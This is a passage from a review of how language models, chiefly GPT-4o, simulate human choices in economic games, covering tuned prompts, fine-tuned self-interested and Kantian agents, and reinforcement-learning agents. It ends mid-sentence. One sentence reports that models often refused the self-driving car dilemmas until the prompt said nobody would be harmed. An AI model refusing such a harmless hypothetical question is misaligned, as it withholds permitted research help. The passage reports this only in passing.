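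Five of the games would allow a sharper test. In each, B chooses between 400 for both players and 750 for A with 375 for herself, a choice Charness and Rabin used to detect reciprocity. When A had given up an allocation that would have left B with nothing, 38% or 39% of Bs sacrificed money to help A. Far fewer did so when A had given up 550 each. A utility function built from the three traits would miss this drop, because none of them concerns reciprocity. But the input to GPT-4o also includes what A gave up. If the tuned agents reproduced the drop, the language model would have supplied a motive missing from the prompted traits, which is the advantage Manning and Horton claim for language models over formulas. The MAE over all 20 games cannot show whether the agents reproduced it.

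### Three players and a smaller gain

For the final test of social preferences, Manning and Horton wrote eight new games and recruited 494 people through the online research platform Prolific. Each person made three choices. In one game, Option A pays the chooser $1.00 and two other players $0.75 each, while Option B pays the chooser $0.50 and the others $1.00 each. The researchers then put people into groups of three and paid bonuses according to one randomly selected member's choice. They had preregistered the games, the prompts and the nine numbers before collecting the data.

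The tuned agents had a mean absolute error of 0.206, about a fifth lower than the 0.259 for untuned GPT-4o. Tuning had reduced the error more in the two-stage games, by half or more in both roles. The tuned agents did at least as well as the alternatives in five of the eight games, which could easily happen by chance.

The improvement shrank partly because the untuned model had less error to remove in the new games. Its error varied a great deal from test to test, while the tuned agents' error hardly changed (0.20, 0.17, 0.15 and 0.21). But this doesn't explain all of the shrinkage, because untuned GPT-4o had about the same error when it played as player B in the two-stage games, and tuning removed 14 points of error there, compared with 5 in the new games.

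Several things changed at once, and each could be responsible:

- *The rules.* With a third player, a concern for the total counts other people twice, and fairness could mean equality with the chooser or among everyone. The numbers were tuned on games in which these questions never came up.
- *The people.* Charness and Rabin's data came from Barcelona and Berkeley about two decades earlier. In a separate set of strategic games, Manning and Horton found that Prolific participants chose quite differently from the original student subjects, even though the games had the same basic structure.
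- *Exposure to the answers.* GPT-4o may have read about Charness and Rabin's results in training, and prompts that mention their three motives could help it recall them. It can't have seen results for the new games.
- *The researchers' knowledge.* The human choices in the two-stage games were public when Manning and Horton wrote their prompt template. Only the three-player test was blind.

Having Prolific participants play Charness and Rabin's original games would at least separate the change of people from the change of rules.

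Guessing 50% every time could well have beaten the tuned agents' error of 0.206. That guess would be off by 50 points in the one game of the eight where people chose unanimously, but Manning and Horton describe the splits in the other seven as fairly even. If those seven shares were within 16 points of an even split on average, guessing 50% would have had the lower overall error. The test therefore provides some evidence that tuning on two-player games helps in three-player games, but little evidence that the resulting predictions are good.

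### Television, taxidermy and swimming

To check whether any set of adjustable numbers would have helped, Manning and Horton repeated the procedure with three traits unrelated to sharing money: fondness for the television show *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and ability to swim. None of the combinations they tried predicted people's choices better than untuned GPT-4o, even in the six games used for fitting. In the two-stage games, the best combination was closer to the human data than the untuned model in 32.5% of cases, further away in 22.5% and identical in the rest. In the three-player games, its MAE was 0.264, slightly worse than the untuned model's.

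The taxidermy control rules out that extra text and a search are enough, but it doesn't show that the particular numbers matter. It is a weak control because taxidermy barely affects the choices, so the search can do little to improve the fit. A stronger control would use the original template with all levels set to 5, or with random levels. If those agents did as well as the tuned ones in the new games, merely mentioning efficiency, self-interest and fairness would explain the improvement, and fitting to human data would have added nothing.

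The untuned model favoured the second option in both the dictator games ("Right") and the three-player games ("Option B"). If GPT-4o tends to pick whichever option comes second, part of the improvement may come from overriding that habit, which is unrelated to social preferences. Swapping the order of the options would test this.

Manning and Horton use a different set of arbitrary prompts to show how overfitting can happen in the 11–20 money request game, which Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. In the level-k theory described earlier, a level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player asks for 19 to undercut a level-0 player, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on. The most common choices among 108 students were 17 (32%)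 and 18 (30%).

Manning and Horton gave GPT-4o ten instructions of the form "You always pick 17", one for each number, and looked for the mixture that best matched the students' choices. The match was perfect because a mixture of these instructions can reproduce any distribution. They then tried two variants of the game in which people mostly asked for 19. The mixture still produced the old distribution and predicted worse than untuned GPT-4o. Historical figures, for which the search put 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar, and Myers–Briggs personality types failed at the fitting stage, because hardly any mixture of them fitted even the original game.

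The instructions based on level-k theory did much better. The best mixture gave 47% of the weight to an agent that varies between levels 1 and 3 and 34% to one that varies between levels 0 and 5, with the rest on simpler behaviour. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. In the original game, the divergence from human choices was 2.7 for untuned GPT-4o and 0.3 for the mixture. In the two variants, it fell from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28. GPT-4o's default behaviour may have helped with the variants, since it usually chooses 19 and people did too. But the mixture also reduced the divergence by at least 53% in each of four new games, which 955 Prolific participants played after the researchers had fixed the prompts.

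### 1,500 games from a family of 883,320

Manning and Horton first defined a family of games, then randomly chose which ones to test. This addresses the suspicion that researchers who test only a few new games happened to pick easy ones.

Every game in the family has two players who each choose a whole number within a range, earn points for the number and may earn a bonus. The games differ in the limits of the range, the size of the bonus, how the chosen number converts to points and what triggers the bonus. For example, the bonus might go to a player who undercuts the other by exactly 3, or to both players if their numbers add up to an even total. Combining all the options gives 883,320 distinct games. The researchers drew 1,500 of them and assigned about three people to each. After exclusions, they had choices from 4,249 people in 1,490 games. The level-k agents had been finished months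 earlier, with weights fitted only to the original 11–20 game.

For each game *s*, they compared the probabilities that the agents and a benchmark had given to the choices people made:

$$\hat\Lambda_s = \frac{1}{m_s}\sum_{j=1}^{m_s}\left[\log \tilde P_{\text{agents}}(y_{s,j}) - \log \tilde P_{\text{benchmark}}(y_{s,j})\right]$$

Here $y_{s,j}$ is the choice of person *j* and $m_s$ is the number of people who played the game. A positive value means that the agents predicted better. Since even one choice with a predicted probability of zero would make the logarithm infinite, Manning and Horton assumed that people follow each model 80% of the time and choose at random otherwise. In a game with ten possible numbers, a number that no agent ever chose still gets a probability of 2%. They did not adjust the cognitive hierarchy model this way because it already includes random players. That model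 resembles level-k theory, except that each player responds to a mixture of all lower levels.

| Model | Probability the agents gave to people's choices, relative to this model | People who made the model's most likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k agents | – | 24.3% |
| Untuned GPT-4o | 1.54 times | 16.8% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1.48 times | 28.5% |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times | 30.4% |
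| Every number equally likely | 1.22 times | – |

The agents beat every benchmark on average, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance. But their advantage is smallest over pure guessing (last row), so pure guessing also beats the other three models on this measure. Much of the agents' apparent success against untuned GPT-4o again comes from how badly that model predicts. The two theories were also better than the agents at predicting the single most likely choice. The agents are good at spreading their predictions over the numbers that people choose. In 86% of the games, every participant picked a number that at least one agent had picked.

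The agents stay ahead however much random play is assumed, but the amount affects the size of their lead in some of these comparisons. Their advantage over Nash equilibrium is 1.38 times when 20% random play is assumed. It falls to about 1.2 times at 30% and rises to about 2.5 times at 5%, because an equilibrium often puts all its probability on one number.

### Why the sample supports a claim about the whole family

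Manning and Horton sampled games at random, so the average $\hat\Lambda_s$ is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole family, including the games nobody has played. The games need not be alike, just as a pollster can estimate average opinion among millions from 1,500 randomly drawn voters who differ from one another. The spread across the sampled games shows how precise the estimate is. For the comparison with untuned GPT-4o, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 1.48 to 1.59.

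This is also why three people per game are enough. Three choices give a poor estimate of behavior in any one game, but the errors average out over 1,490 games, and adding games improves precision more than adding people to the same games. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues use a similar framework to study how well economic models transfer.

The guarantee covers the average over a particular population of games, not each individual game. Untuned GPT-4o predicted at least as well as the agents in over a quarter of the sampled games, though with three people per game many of those results are noise. The average also depends on how often each kind of game comes up. Seven of the eleven bonus rules account for about 30% of the family but made up about 60% of the sample because of an error in removing duplicates. Manning and Horton consider this harmless because the agents did not do significantly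 worse than any benchmark under any bonus rule. However, the agents were clearly better than pure guessing under only seven of the eleven rules.

The confidence interval is evidence only about the family of games that the sample came from. Dictator games, three-player games, repeated games and negotiations in ordinary language had no chance of being sampled, though the agents might predict well in those too. The interval is also no evidence about other groups of people or other language models, since every participant came from Prolific and every agent was a copy of GPT-4o.

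The result is not evidence about social preferences, because the level-k prompts describe how many steps ahead an agent thinks and never mention what the other player receives. The evidence on social preferences is still the 20 two-stage games and the eight three-player games, which the researchers did not sample from a larger set. A similar test is possible for social preferences. Stanley and colleagues' 625 choices between two allocations form a small set from which games could be drawn. A researcher could define a larger set with more players and an earlier move by someone else, tune agents on a few dictator games, and then draw the test games at random.

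### Generic methods in the 11–20 game

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion with the 11–20 game. They had eight language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, play it 1,000 times each. The more advanced models, except for GPT-3.5, mostly asked for 19 or 20, and no model's distribution of choices matched the human one. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their choices at all in the two variants.

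They then tried the usual ways of making a language model behave more like a person:

- Asking it to reason step by step, take a deep breath or treat the task as important made little difference to the largest models and did not make the smaller ones more human-like.
- Personas based on the demographic details of 143 people did not make the answers more varied.
- When the prompt included three worked examples, the models mostly copied the numbers in them.
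- Giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 access to the original paper, with its results, brought them closer to people, but the difference remained significant.
- Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the original subjects' choices and reasons produced a distribution that a statistical test could not tell apart from the human one.

The last result is the only success, but it was not a held-out test, because Gao and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the same student answers they had trained it on. The "You always pick 17" agents passed that test perfectly and failed when the rules changed. The fine-tuned GPT-4o might have done better, but Gao and colleagues did not report how it played the variants, and they say the result does not indicate how it would handle new situations. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on a large collection of human choices from other experiments, had something closer to a held-out test.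 Its answers varied but did not match people's.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, language models were not good stand-ins for people by default. Untuned GPT-4o, for example, asked for 19 in 87% of Manning and Horton's trials. Gao and colleagues tested generic methods, none of which told the model how deeply to reason about its opponent. Manning and Horton gave the model that instruction and used human data to decide how many agents should reason at each level. Their success shows that the right instructions can help when a researcher already has a good theory of the behaviour and some human data from a closely related game. In a domain with neither, Gao and colleagues' results are the better guide.

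Their study also suggests that measuring one trait at a time can be misleading. Claude 3 Opus explained some of its high requests as a way to let the other player gain more. If that explanation is accurate, researchers using a level-k analysis would misread its concern for fairness as shallow reasoning, much as researchers who ignore planning can misread shortsightedness as selfishness.

### Newer models

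GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated either study on current models. The closest recent work is *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 on the 11–20 game and three other games. The prompt either described how deeply the opponent reasons or listed some of its past choices, and the researchers scored whether the model found the best response. This measures whether a model can reason at a required depth, so a model with a perfect score could still poorly predict the choices of students who mostly ask for 17 or 18.

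Teo hypothesises that beyond a certain size, models reason toward the equilibrium and away from the way people play. If so, a newer untuned model would be a worse benchmark and tuning would be more valuable, provided the model still follows an instruction to think only one or two steps ahead. The original parameter values may not carry over in any case, because another model may interpret an inequity aversion of 10 differently from GPT-4o. A replication should therefore run the original prompts unchanged on the new model, then refit them, and compare both versions on the same held-out games.

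## A language model fine-tuned on one game and tested on others

Manning and Horton changed only GPT-4o's instructions, whereas Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model itself in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They trained one copy to be purely self-interested and another to be partly moral, using only examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma. They then tested both copies on two other games, on dilemmas about self-driving cars and on price setting. Three of the four researchers, Chen, Hansen and Lu, also wrote the certification proposal described earlier, which depends on this kind of training carrying over to new settings.

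### Playing against a copy of oneself

The moral agent is a version of *homo moralis*, which Alger and Weibull introduced in 2013. Let *x* be the agent's plan for a game, covering what it would do as first mover and as second mover, and let $\hat y$ be the plan it expects from the other player. $\Pi(x,\hat y)$ is its expected payoff when it is equally likely to be in either role. Its utility is

$$U(x,\hat y) = (1-\kappa)\,\Pi(x,\hat y) + \kappa\,\Pi(x,x)$$

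The last term is the payoff the agent would get if the other player followed the same plan. Economists call this concern Kantian, after Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow. The agent is purely self-interested when κ = 0. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5 for the moral agent.

In the first test dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player R = 45, mutual defection pays each P = 15, and a lone defector gets T = 90 while the cooperator gets S = 10. Suppose the agent expects 33% of others to cooperate as first movers, 28% to return cooperation and 11% to cooperate after a defection. Four of its possible plans then compare as follows.

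| Plan | Payoff given these beliefs | Payoff against a copy | Utility at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 31.5 | 15 | 23.3 |
| Cooperate first, return cooperation | 22.4 | 45 | 33.7 |
| Cooperate first, defect second | 29.8 | 50 | 39.9 |
| Defect first, cooperate only after a defection | 29.8 | 50 | 39.9 |

A self-interested agent should always defect. The moral agent, when it meets its own copy, does best if one of them defects while the other cooperates and chance decides which, because a cooperator and a defector earn 100 between them (T + S), while two cooperators earn 90 (2R). The Kantian concern therefore favours mutual cooperation only when 2R is greater than T + S.

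### People and GPT-4o in 18 games

In a dictator game, this concern cannot be distinguished from altruism. Suppose the experimenter multiplies any gift by *m*, and each player is equally likely to be the dictator. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2021) shows that an altruist who gives weight *b* to the other's payoff and 1 − *b* to her own gives everything if *b*/(1 − *b*) exceeds 1/*m*. A *homo moralis* gives everything if κ exceeds 1/*m*, so every possible choice is consistent with either preference.

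They therefore had 136 people play 18 strategic games, choosing for both roles and stating what they expected others to do. Six were sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. The other twelve were simplified versions of the trust and ultimatum games:

- *Trust game.* If the first mover doesn't invest, both get P. If she invests, the second mover either returns money, so that both get R, or keeps it, which gives him T and leaves her with S.
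- *Ultimatum game.* The proposer offers either an equal split of 50 each or a low offer P, which would leave her with T. If the responder rejects the low offer, both get S, which is always 10.

The fitted model subtracts the Fehr–Schmidt penalties α and β from the *homo moralis* utility and adds a logit choice rule with noise λ. Van Leeuwen and Alger's draft describes two types of people, both with a Kantian concern. One type is also averse to inequity, and the other is spiteful, meaning that it dislikes being behind and likes being ahead. The draft also reports that models with a Kantian term predicted held-out choices better than models without one. The published version describes two or three types, who combine the Kantian concern with a dislike of being ahead, being behind, or both.

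Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same games, 50 times each. Its estimated α was 0.04 (0.16 for people), its β 0.61 (0.24 for people) and its κ 0.05 (0.10 for people). Chen and colleagues' proposal gives a higher α for GPT-4o, 0.18. GPT-4o's choice noise was 1.8, compared with 7.2 for people. Across the six dilemmas, between 15% and 50% of people returned cooperation, while GPT-4o did so 90% to 100% of the time.

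### Training on 400 worked answers

Each agent's training set consisted of 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, all whole numbers from 0 to 100. For each dilemma, the researchers calculated the plan that maximised the chosen utility function. They always assumed the beliefs in the example above, which are the averages of what van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects said they expected of others. They wrote out the calculation and the plan as a model answer, then fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce these answers. This method gives the agent the solution every time, whereas reinforcement learning with moral rewards requires it to discover good actions by trial and error.

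In one example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other player gets 34. The second mover cooperates with probability 0.28 after cooperation and 0.11 after defection, so the first mover's expected payoff is 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting. A self-interested first mover should therefore cooperate. A self-interested second mover defects either way, so the model answer is "1|0|0", where 1 stands for cooperation.

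In 320 of the 400 examples, the right plan for the target agent differed from the plans of other types, such as altruists and inequity-averse agents. The researchers drew the remaining 80 at random from the eligible payoffs. This selection was supposed to teach the agents one specific preference.

The test games were the same 18 that GPT-4o had played. The six dilemmas test new payoffs in the training game, and the trust and ultimatum games test transfer to other games. Lu and colleagues limited answers to 20 characters and discarded those that began with reasoning. The agents had learned to work out expected payoffs step by step, but had to answer the test questions without writing out their reasoning.

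### The self-interested agent

Second movers' choices test the self-interested agent, which Lu and colleagues call the rational agent, most clearly because its best reply never depends on what it expects others to do. It should defect, keep the money and accept any offer. Rejecting a low offer leaves the responder with 10, while accepting pays between 15 and 40.

| Agent | Returns cooperation (prisoner's dilemma) | Returns money (trust game) | Accepts the low offer (ultimatum game) |
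|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-interested utility* | *0%* | *0%* | *100%* |
| Rational agent | 0% | 55% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-4o told to be self-interested | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| o3-mini and o4-mini, not fine-tuned | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| People | 31% | 33% | 91% |

The rational agent's replies were perfect in the game it was fine-tuned on. Prompting GPT-4o to be purely self-interested did not have the same effect, as it still returned cooperation almost every time.

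This breaks down in the trust game. A second mover who has received an investment faces the same kind of choice as one whose partner has just cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. She can leave both players with R, or take T and leave the other with S. In the dilemma with T = 90, R = 65 and S = 10, the rational agent always took the 90. In the two trust games with the same T and S, it returned the money 66% of the time when R was 60 and 82% of the time when R was 70. Neither inequity aversion nor a Kantian concern can explain this gap, because the two situations are almost identical under those motives. People reciprocated cooperation and returned money about equally often.

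The agent also became more generous when keeping the money paid more, whereas people became less generous. The agent returned money 24% to 40% of the time when keeping it paid 80, and 66% to 82% of the time when keeping it paid 90.

The wording of the trust game may partly explain this result. As printed, the prompt first says that the second mover has no choice if the first mover picks LEFT, then lists payoffs for the second mover's choices after LEFT. Returns also fell from 55% to 9% in a robustness check that removed the "identity cues", apparently the text that describes who the agent is and what it wants. In the trust game, these cues seem to determine whether the agent looks selfish, although Lu and colleagues conclude that they have little effect.

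With or without the cues, the agent's acceptance rate in the ultimatum game fell from 100% for an offer of 40 to zero for an offer of 15. Lu and colleagues describe its average acceptance rate of 56% as high and consistent with its beliefs about the other player, but 15 points are better than 10 whatever the agent believes. The agent accepted 96% of offers of 30, which left the proposer with 70, but only 24% of offers of 25, which left her with 75. A Fehr–Schmidt responder with α between 0.3 and 0.5 would also switch from accepting to rejecting between these two offers. Training on a utility function with α = 0 therefore produced an agent that rejects unfair offers much more often than people do, and more often than GPT-4o did before training.

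o3-mini and o4-mini behaved like *homo economicus* in all three games without any fine-tuning. These models reason internally before answering, so a short answer limit may matter less to them. Letting the fine-tuned agent write out its calculation before answering would show whether it has learned the wrong preference or simply cannot apply the right one without working through the numbers.

### Always cooperating first

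The agent's first moves in the training game were also wrong. In the first dilemma (90, 45, 15, 10), the training beliefs give an expected payoff of 0.28 × 45 + 0.72 × 10 = 19.8 for cooperating first and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 15 = 23.25 for defecting first. The agent should have defected, but it cooperated in every session. Under the training beliefs, defecting first was the better choice in five of the six dilemmas, but the agent cooperated in all of them.

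The agent's beliefs about other players don't explain its choices. In the first dilemma, it said that about 50% of others would return cooperation and 47% would cooperate after a defection. Given those beliefs, cooperating is worth 27.5 and defecting about 50. Its stated beliefs imply that it should have defected as first mover in all six dilemmas.

Lu and colleagues think their selection of training examples caused this. To distinguish self-interest from a dislike of being behind, they had included many dilemmas in which a self-interested first mover should cooperate. Since a self-interested second mover always defects, the correct answer to all of them is "1|0|0". The agent could match much of its training data by always giving that answer, and it gave the same answer in every test dilemma.

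The rational agent may have carried a fixed habit over to the other games too. Its first answer was 1 in all 18 games, and 1 always stood for LEFT, the cooperative option. Given its stated beliefs, its first moves in the trust and ultimatum games were right in 11 of 12 cases, but an agent that always picked LEFT would have scored the same. Swapping the labels in half of the test games would show whether the agent was following a habit or acting on its beliefs.

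### The moral agent

The moral agent followed its utility function more closely in the training game. In the four dilemmas with the highest rewards for mutual cooperation, it cooperated first and returned cooperation every time, as it should. In the first dilemma, where a *homo moralis* prefers one player to exploit the other, it returned cooperation only 32% of the time. A rule such as "always cooperate" would not produce this drop. Its one clear mistake as a second mover was in the dilemma with R = 55, where it always returned cooperation although defecting would have given it about 0.4 more points of utility.

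Two of the trust games are more revealing. In both, R is 50 and T and S add up to 100, so two copies of the agent would each earn 50 on average whether the second mover returned the money or kept it. The Kantian term therefore favors neither choice, and self-interest should lead the agent to keep the money. But it returned the money 30% of the time when that meant earning 30 fewer points, and 100% of the time when it meant earning 40 fewer.

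The agent also failed in the ultimatum game. It always proposed an equal split, so it would never receive a low offer from a copy of itself. The Kantian term therefore does not affect how it should respond to one, and self-interest again favors accepting. The agent accepted 49% of low offers on average and only 2% of the lowest.

Given its beliefs, the agent was right to split equally, although Lu and colleagues write that a Kantian proposer offers an unequal split. With these payoffs, two copies of the agent earn 50 on average from either an equal split or an unequal one that the responder accepts, so the right offer depends on whether the proposer expects an unequal split to be accepted. The agent expected responders to reject many low offers.

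### Recovering the parameters

Lu and colleagues then estimated the utility function from each agent's choices. When van Leeuwen and Alger selected payoffs for their study of people, they simulated choices from known parameters to check that the estimates would recover them. The fine-tuned agents allow a similar check, because their training answers also came from known parameter values.

| Parameter | Rational: training value | Rational: estimate | Moral: training value | Moral: estimate | GPT-4o | People |
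|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (behind) | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| β (ahead) | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| κ | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| λ (noise) | – | 4.53 | – | 2.41 | 1.77 | 7.19 |

The best result is the moral agent's κ, which rose from 0.05 to 0.41 against a target of 0.5. Its β is 0.44 but should be zero. The rational agent's β fell by almost two thirds but remained far from zero, and its κ moved away from zero. The standard errors for both βs and the rational agent's κ are 0.02 or less, so sampling error cannot account for these gaps.

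Lu and colleagues suggest that κ may be weakly identified when an agent expects others to act as it does. If $\hat y$ equals *x*, the two terms of the *homo moralis* utility are the same and κ drops out. This is a real problem, but it fits the moral agent, whose κ came out fairly close to the target, better than the rational agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the moral agent expected cooperation rates of 85%, 80% and 17% at the three decision points, similar to its own rates of 98%, 89% and 6%. The rational agent expected 50%, 50% and 46%, but its own rates were 100%, 0% and 0%. Lu and colleagues also mention the small size and narrow coverage of the training data, which seems a more plausible explanation.

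The pooled estimates also combine choices that imply different parameter values. Taken alone, the rational agent's replies in the prisoner's dilemma imply that β and κ are close to zero, as intended. In one dilemma, it always defected even though returning cooperation would have lowered its payoff by only 5 points. Its replies in the trust game imply much higher values, so the pooled estimates fall in between and describe neither game. Its ultimatum game choices suggest an α between 0.3 and 0.5, while the pooled estimate is slightly negative. With the pooled values, the model predicts that the agent will accept every low offer more often than not, including the offer of 15 that it never accepted.

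The resulting estimates can be misleading. The rational agent's β of 0.22 is almost the same as the human 0.24, but people returned cooperation in 31% of cases and the agent never did. Lu and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's estimated parameters are best read as "pseudo-true values", which summarise behaviour within an assumed model and may not correspond to anything inside the language model. The same caution applies to the fine-tuned agents. Estimating the parameters separately for each game would show the inconsistency directly, and fitting them to two games and predicting the third would provide a held-out test.

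### Self-driving cars

The first test in a new domain used questions from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's 2016 research on self-driving cars, which Lu and colleagues discuss as part of the Moral Machine experiment. In these questions, a car can either stay on course and kill pedestrians or swerve and kill its passengers. Each agent answered every version 200 times. The system prompt stated that nobody would be harmed, because the models had often refused to answer without that assurance.

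In the first set of questions, with one passenger and ten pedestrians, GPT-4o and both fine-tuned agents said in every session that swerving was the moral choice. About three quarters of people agreed. Because the question is about what is moral, the answers do not show what a self-interested agent would do. They also cannot distinguish the two utility functions, because the agents all gave the same answer.

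The second set is more useful because the agent states how likely it would be to buy each kind of car. The agent imagines itself in the car with either a family member or a coworker, facing 20 pedestrians. A self-interested agent should want the car that protects its passengers, since it is one of them. Who rides with it should make no difference, because nobody else's survival enters its utility.

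| Likelihood of buying (0–100) | Rational agent | Moral agent | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that saves the most lives, with family member | 20 | 66 | 66 | 27 |
| Car that saves the most lives, with coworker | 88 | 67 | 71 | 37 |
| Car that protects passengers, with family member | 0 | 7 | 14 | 46 |
| Car that protects passengers, with coworker | 1 | 2 | 21 | 41 |

The rational agent's responses contradicted both predictions. It showed almost no interest in the car that would save its life, and the companion made a large difference. Lu and colleagues interpret the drop from 88 to 20 as self-interest responding to higher personal stakes, but the agent's own life is at stake in both versions. Concern for family might explain the drop, but the training function has no term for it, and an agent that cared about its family should have wanted the protective car.

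The averages also hide all-or-nothing answers. A mean of 20 with the reported standard deviation of 40.1 is only possible on this scale if 40 of the 200 answers were 100 and the other 160 were 0.

The utility function makes no definite prediction about the level for the moral agent. The Kantian term favours cars that save the most lives, because more people would survive if everyone bought them, while self-interest favours cars that protect their passengers. The balance depends on how often the agent expects to be a passenger or a pedestrian, which nobody specified. The agent's indifference to the companion fits the function, but its answers about the life-saving car are also close to GPT-4o's, so fine-tuning seems to have changed little here.

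### Setting prices

In the pricing test, two agents sell similar products for 300 rounds. Each unit costs 1 to make, and seller *i* sells

$$q_i = \frac{100}{1 + e^{4(p_i-p_j)} + e^{4p_i-8}}$$

units at price $p_i$ when its rival charges $p_j$. If both sellers maximise their own profit in a single round, they charge 1.47, the Nash equilibrium price. A monopolist controlling both products would charge 1.93. One version of the prompt emphasises protecting long-run profit, while the other encourages experiments and mentions that undercutting a rival usually raises sales. Lu and colleagues ran each version three times and averaged the prices in the last 20 rounds.

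| Pair of agents | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o agents | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two rational agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The rational agents' price of 1.48 is close to the Nash price, but a price of 1.73 would also have been consistent with self-interest. In a repeated game, self-interested sellers can sustain high prices if each expects the other to punish undercutting. Because a self-interested utility function is compatible with a wide range of prices, the result tests it only weakly.

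The moral agents priced slightly below the Nash level under the undercutting prompt, which Lu and colleagues consider consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. The utility function implies the opposite. A seller with a Kantian concern asks what would happen if her rival charged the same price as she does, and for sellers the answer is that higher prices would pay. When two sellers with the same κ meet in a single round, their equilibrium price *p* satisfies

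$$4(p-1)\left[1-(1+\kappa)s\right] = 1, \qquad s = \frac{1}{2+e^{4p-8}}$$

where *s* is each seller's market share. With κ = 0, this gives the Nash price of 1.47, and with κ = 1 it gives the monopoly price. With κ = 0.5, the price is 1.71. The moral agents charged less than that under both prompts, and less than the rational agents did.

Lower prices would fit a moral utility function that also included customers, but the one used in training includes only the two players' payoffs. If the low prices come from imperfect training, an agent that followed this function more closely might collude more, which would weaken the suggestion that preference-aligned agents could reduce the risk of collusion.

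A one-round version would give definite predictions. If a seller knows that its rival will charge 1.60, it should charge about 1.53 if it is self-interested and about 1.70 if it is a *homo moralis* with κ = 0.5. These predictions lie on opposite sides of the rival's price, so an agent that was only cautious or slow to change its price could not pass the test by accident.

### Safety benchmarks

Lu and colleagues also ran four standard safety tests. On StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the score rose from 0.22 for GPT-4o to 0.84 after fine-tuning. On XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that contain alarming words, the score rose from 0.92 to 0.96. The fine-tuned model scored 0.97 on both parts of BBQ, a test of social bias, and its accuracy on factual questions hardly changed.

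These are large changes for 400 examples about a prisoner's dilemma, but they are not evidence that a preference transferred, because a utility function over payoffs cannot predict them. Lu and colleagues do not say whether "the fine-tuned model" was the rational or the moral agent, although the two were trained toward different goals. The improvement may come from training on careful, step-by-step answers of any kind. Fine-tuning a third copy of the model on the same 400 dilemmas with randomly chosen plans would test this. If its resistance to jailbreaks rose just as much, the utility functions would not have caused the improvement.

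## Agents trained by reinforcement learning to value others' rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent discovers by trial and error a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high total reward, whereas Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the right answer to every training dilemma. Developers can build in a social preference by adding a social term to the agent's own reward, such as a penalty for inequality, a share of what others earn, or a penalty for breaking a norm. In the studies below, the researchers chose this term themselves instead of inferring it from people's judgments, so they know exactly what the agent should value. That ought to make held-out tests easy to design, but most of the evidence comes from the games and partners that the agents trained with.

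### A penalty for inequality

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted the Fehr–Schmidt model to video games in which five agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. Two agents rarely eat at the same moment, so comparing rewards step by step would say little about who is ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which old rewards gradually fade:

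$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\,0), \qquad e_j^t = d\,e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $r_i^t$ is agent *i*'s own reward at step *t*, $e_j^t$ is agent *j*'s running total, *N* is the number of agents, and *d* sets how slowly old rewards fade.

The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. These values are very different from the human estimates, and the two can't be compared directly because the agent incurs the penalty again at every step until the gap fades. Suppose *d* is 0.95 and one agent eats an apple while nobody else eats. It is ahead by 1, then by 0.95, then by 0.90, and so on, which adds up to 20. With β = 0.05, the penalties add up to 1, which equals the reward for the apple. In a one-off choice, β would have to be 1 to cancel the gain. A developer therefore can't use these values unchanged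 to predict how the agent would divide money in a dictator game.

The agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and an area that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, agents can fine one another.

Aversion to being ahead worked best in Cleanup, provided that enough agents had it. Aversion to being behind worked best in Harvest, even when only one of the five agents had it, because that agent fined those who took more. Hughes and colleagues think the inequality penalty helps because it immediately lowers the reward of an agent that overharvests. The damage from overharvesting comes much later, and a learning agent has trouble connecting it to its cause.

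These results come from measuring agents during training as they learned together in a fixed group. They show that the social term changes what the group learns to do, but not how one of these agents would treat strangers or behave in another game.

### A target for dividing rewards

In the utility function given earlier, McKee and colleagues penalise each agent for departing from its target angle for social value orientation (SVO). The agent's actual angle is

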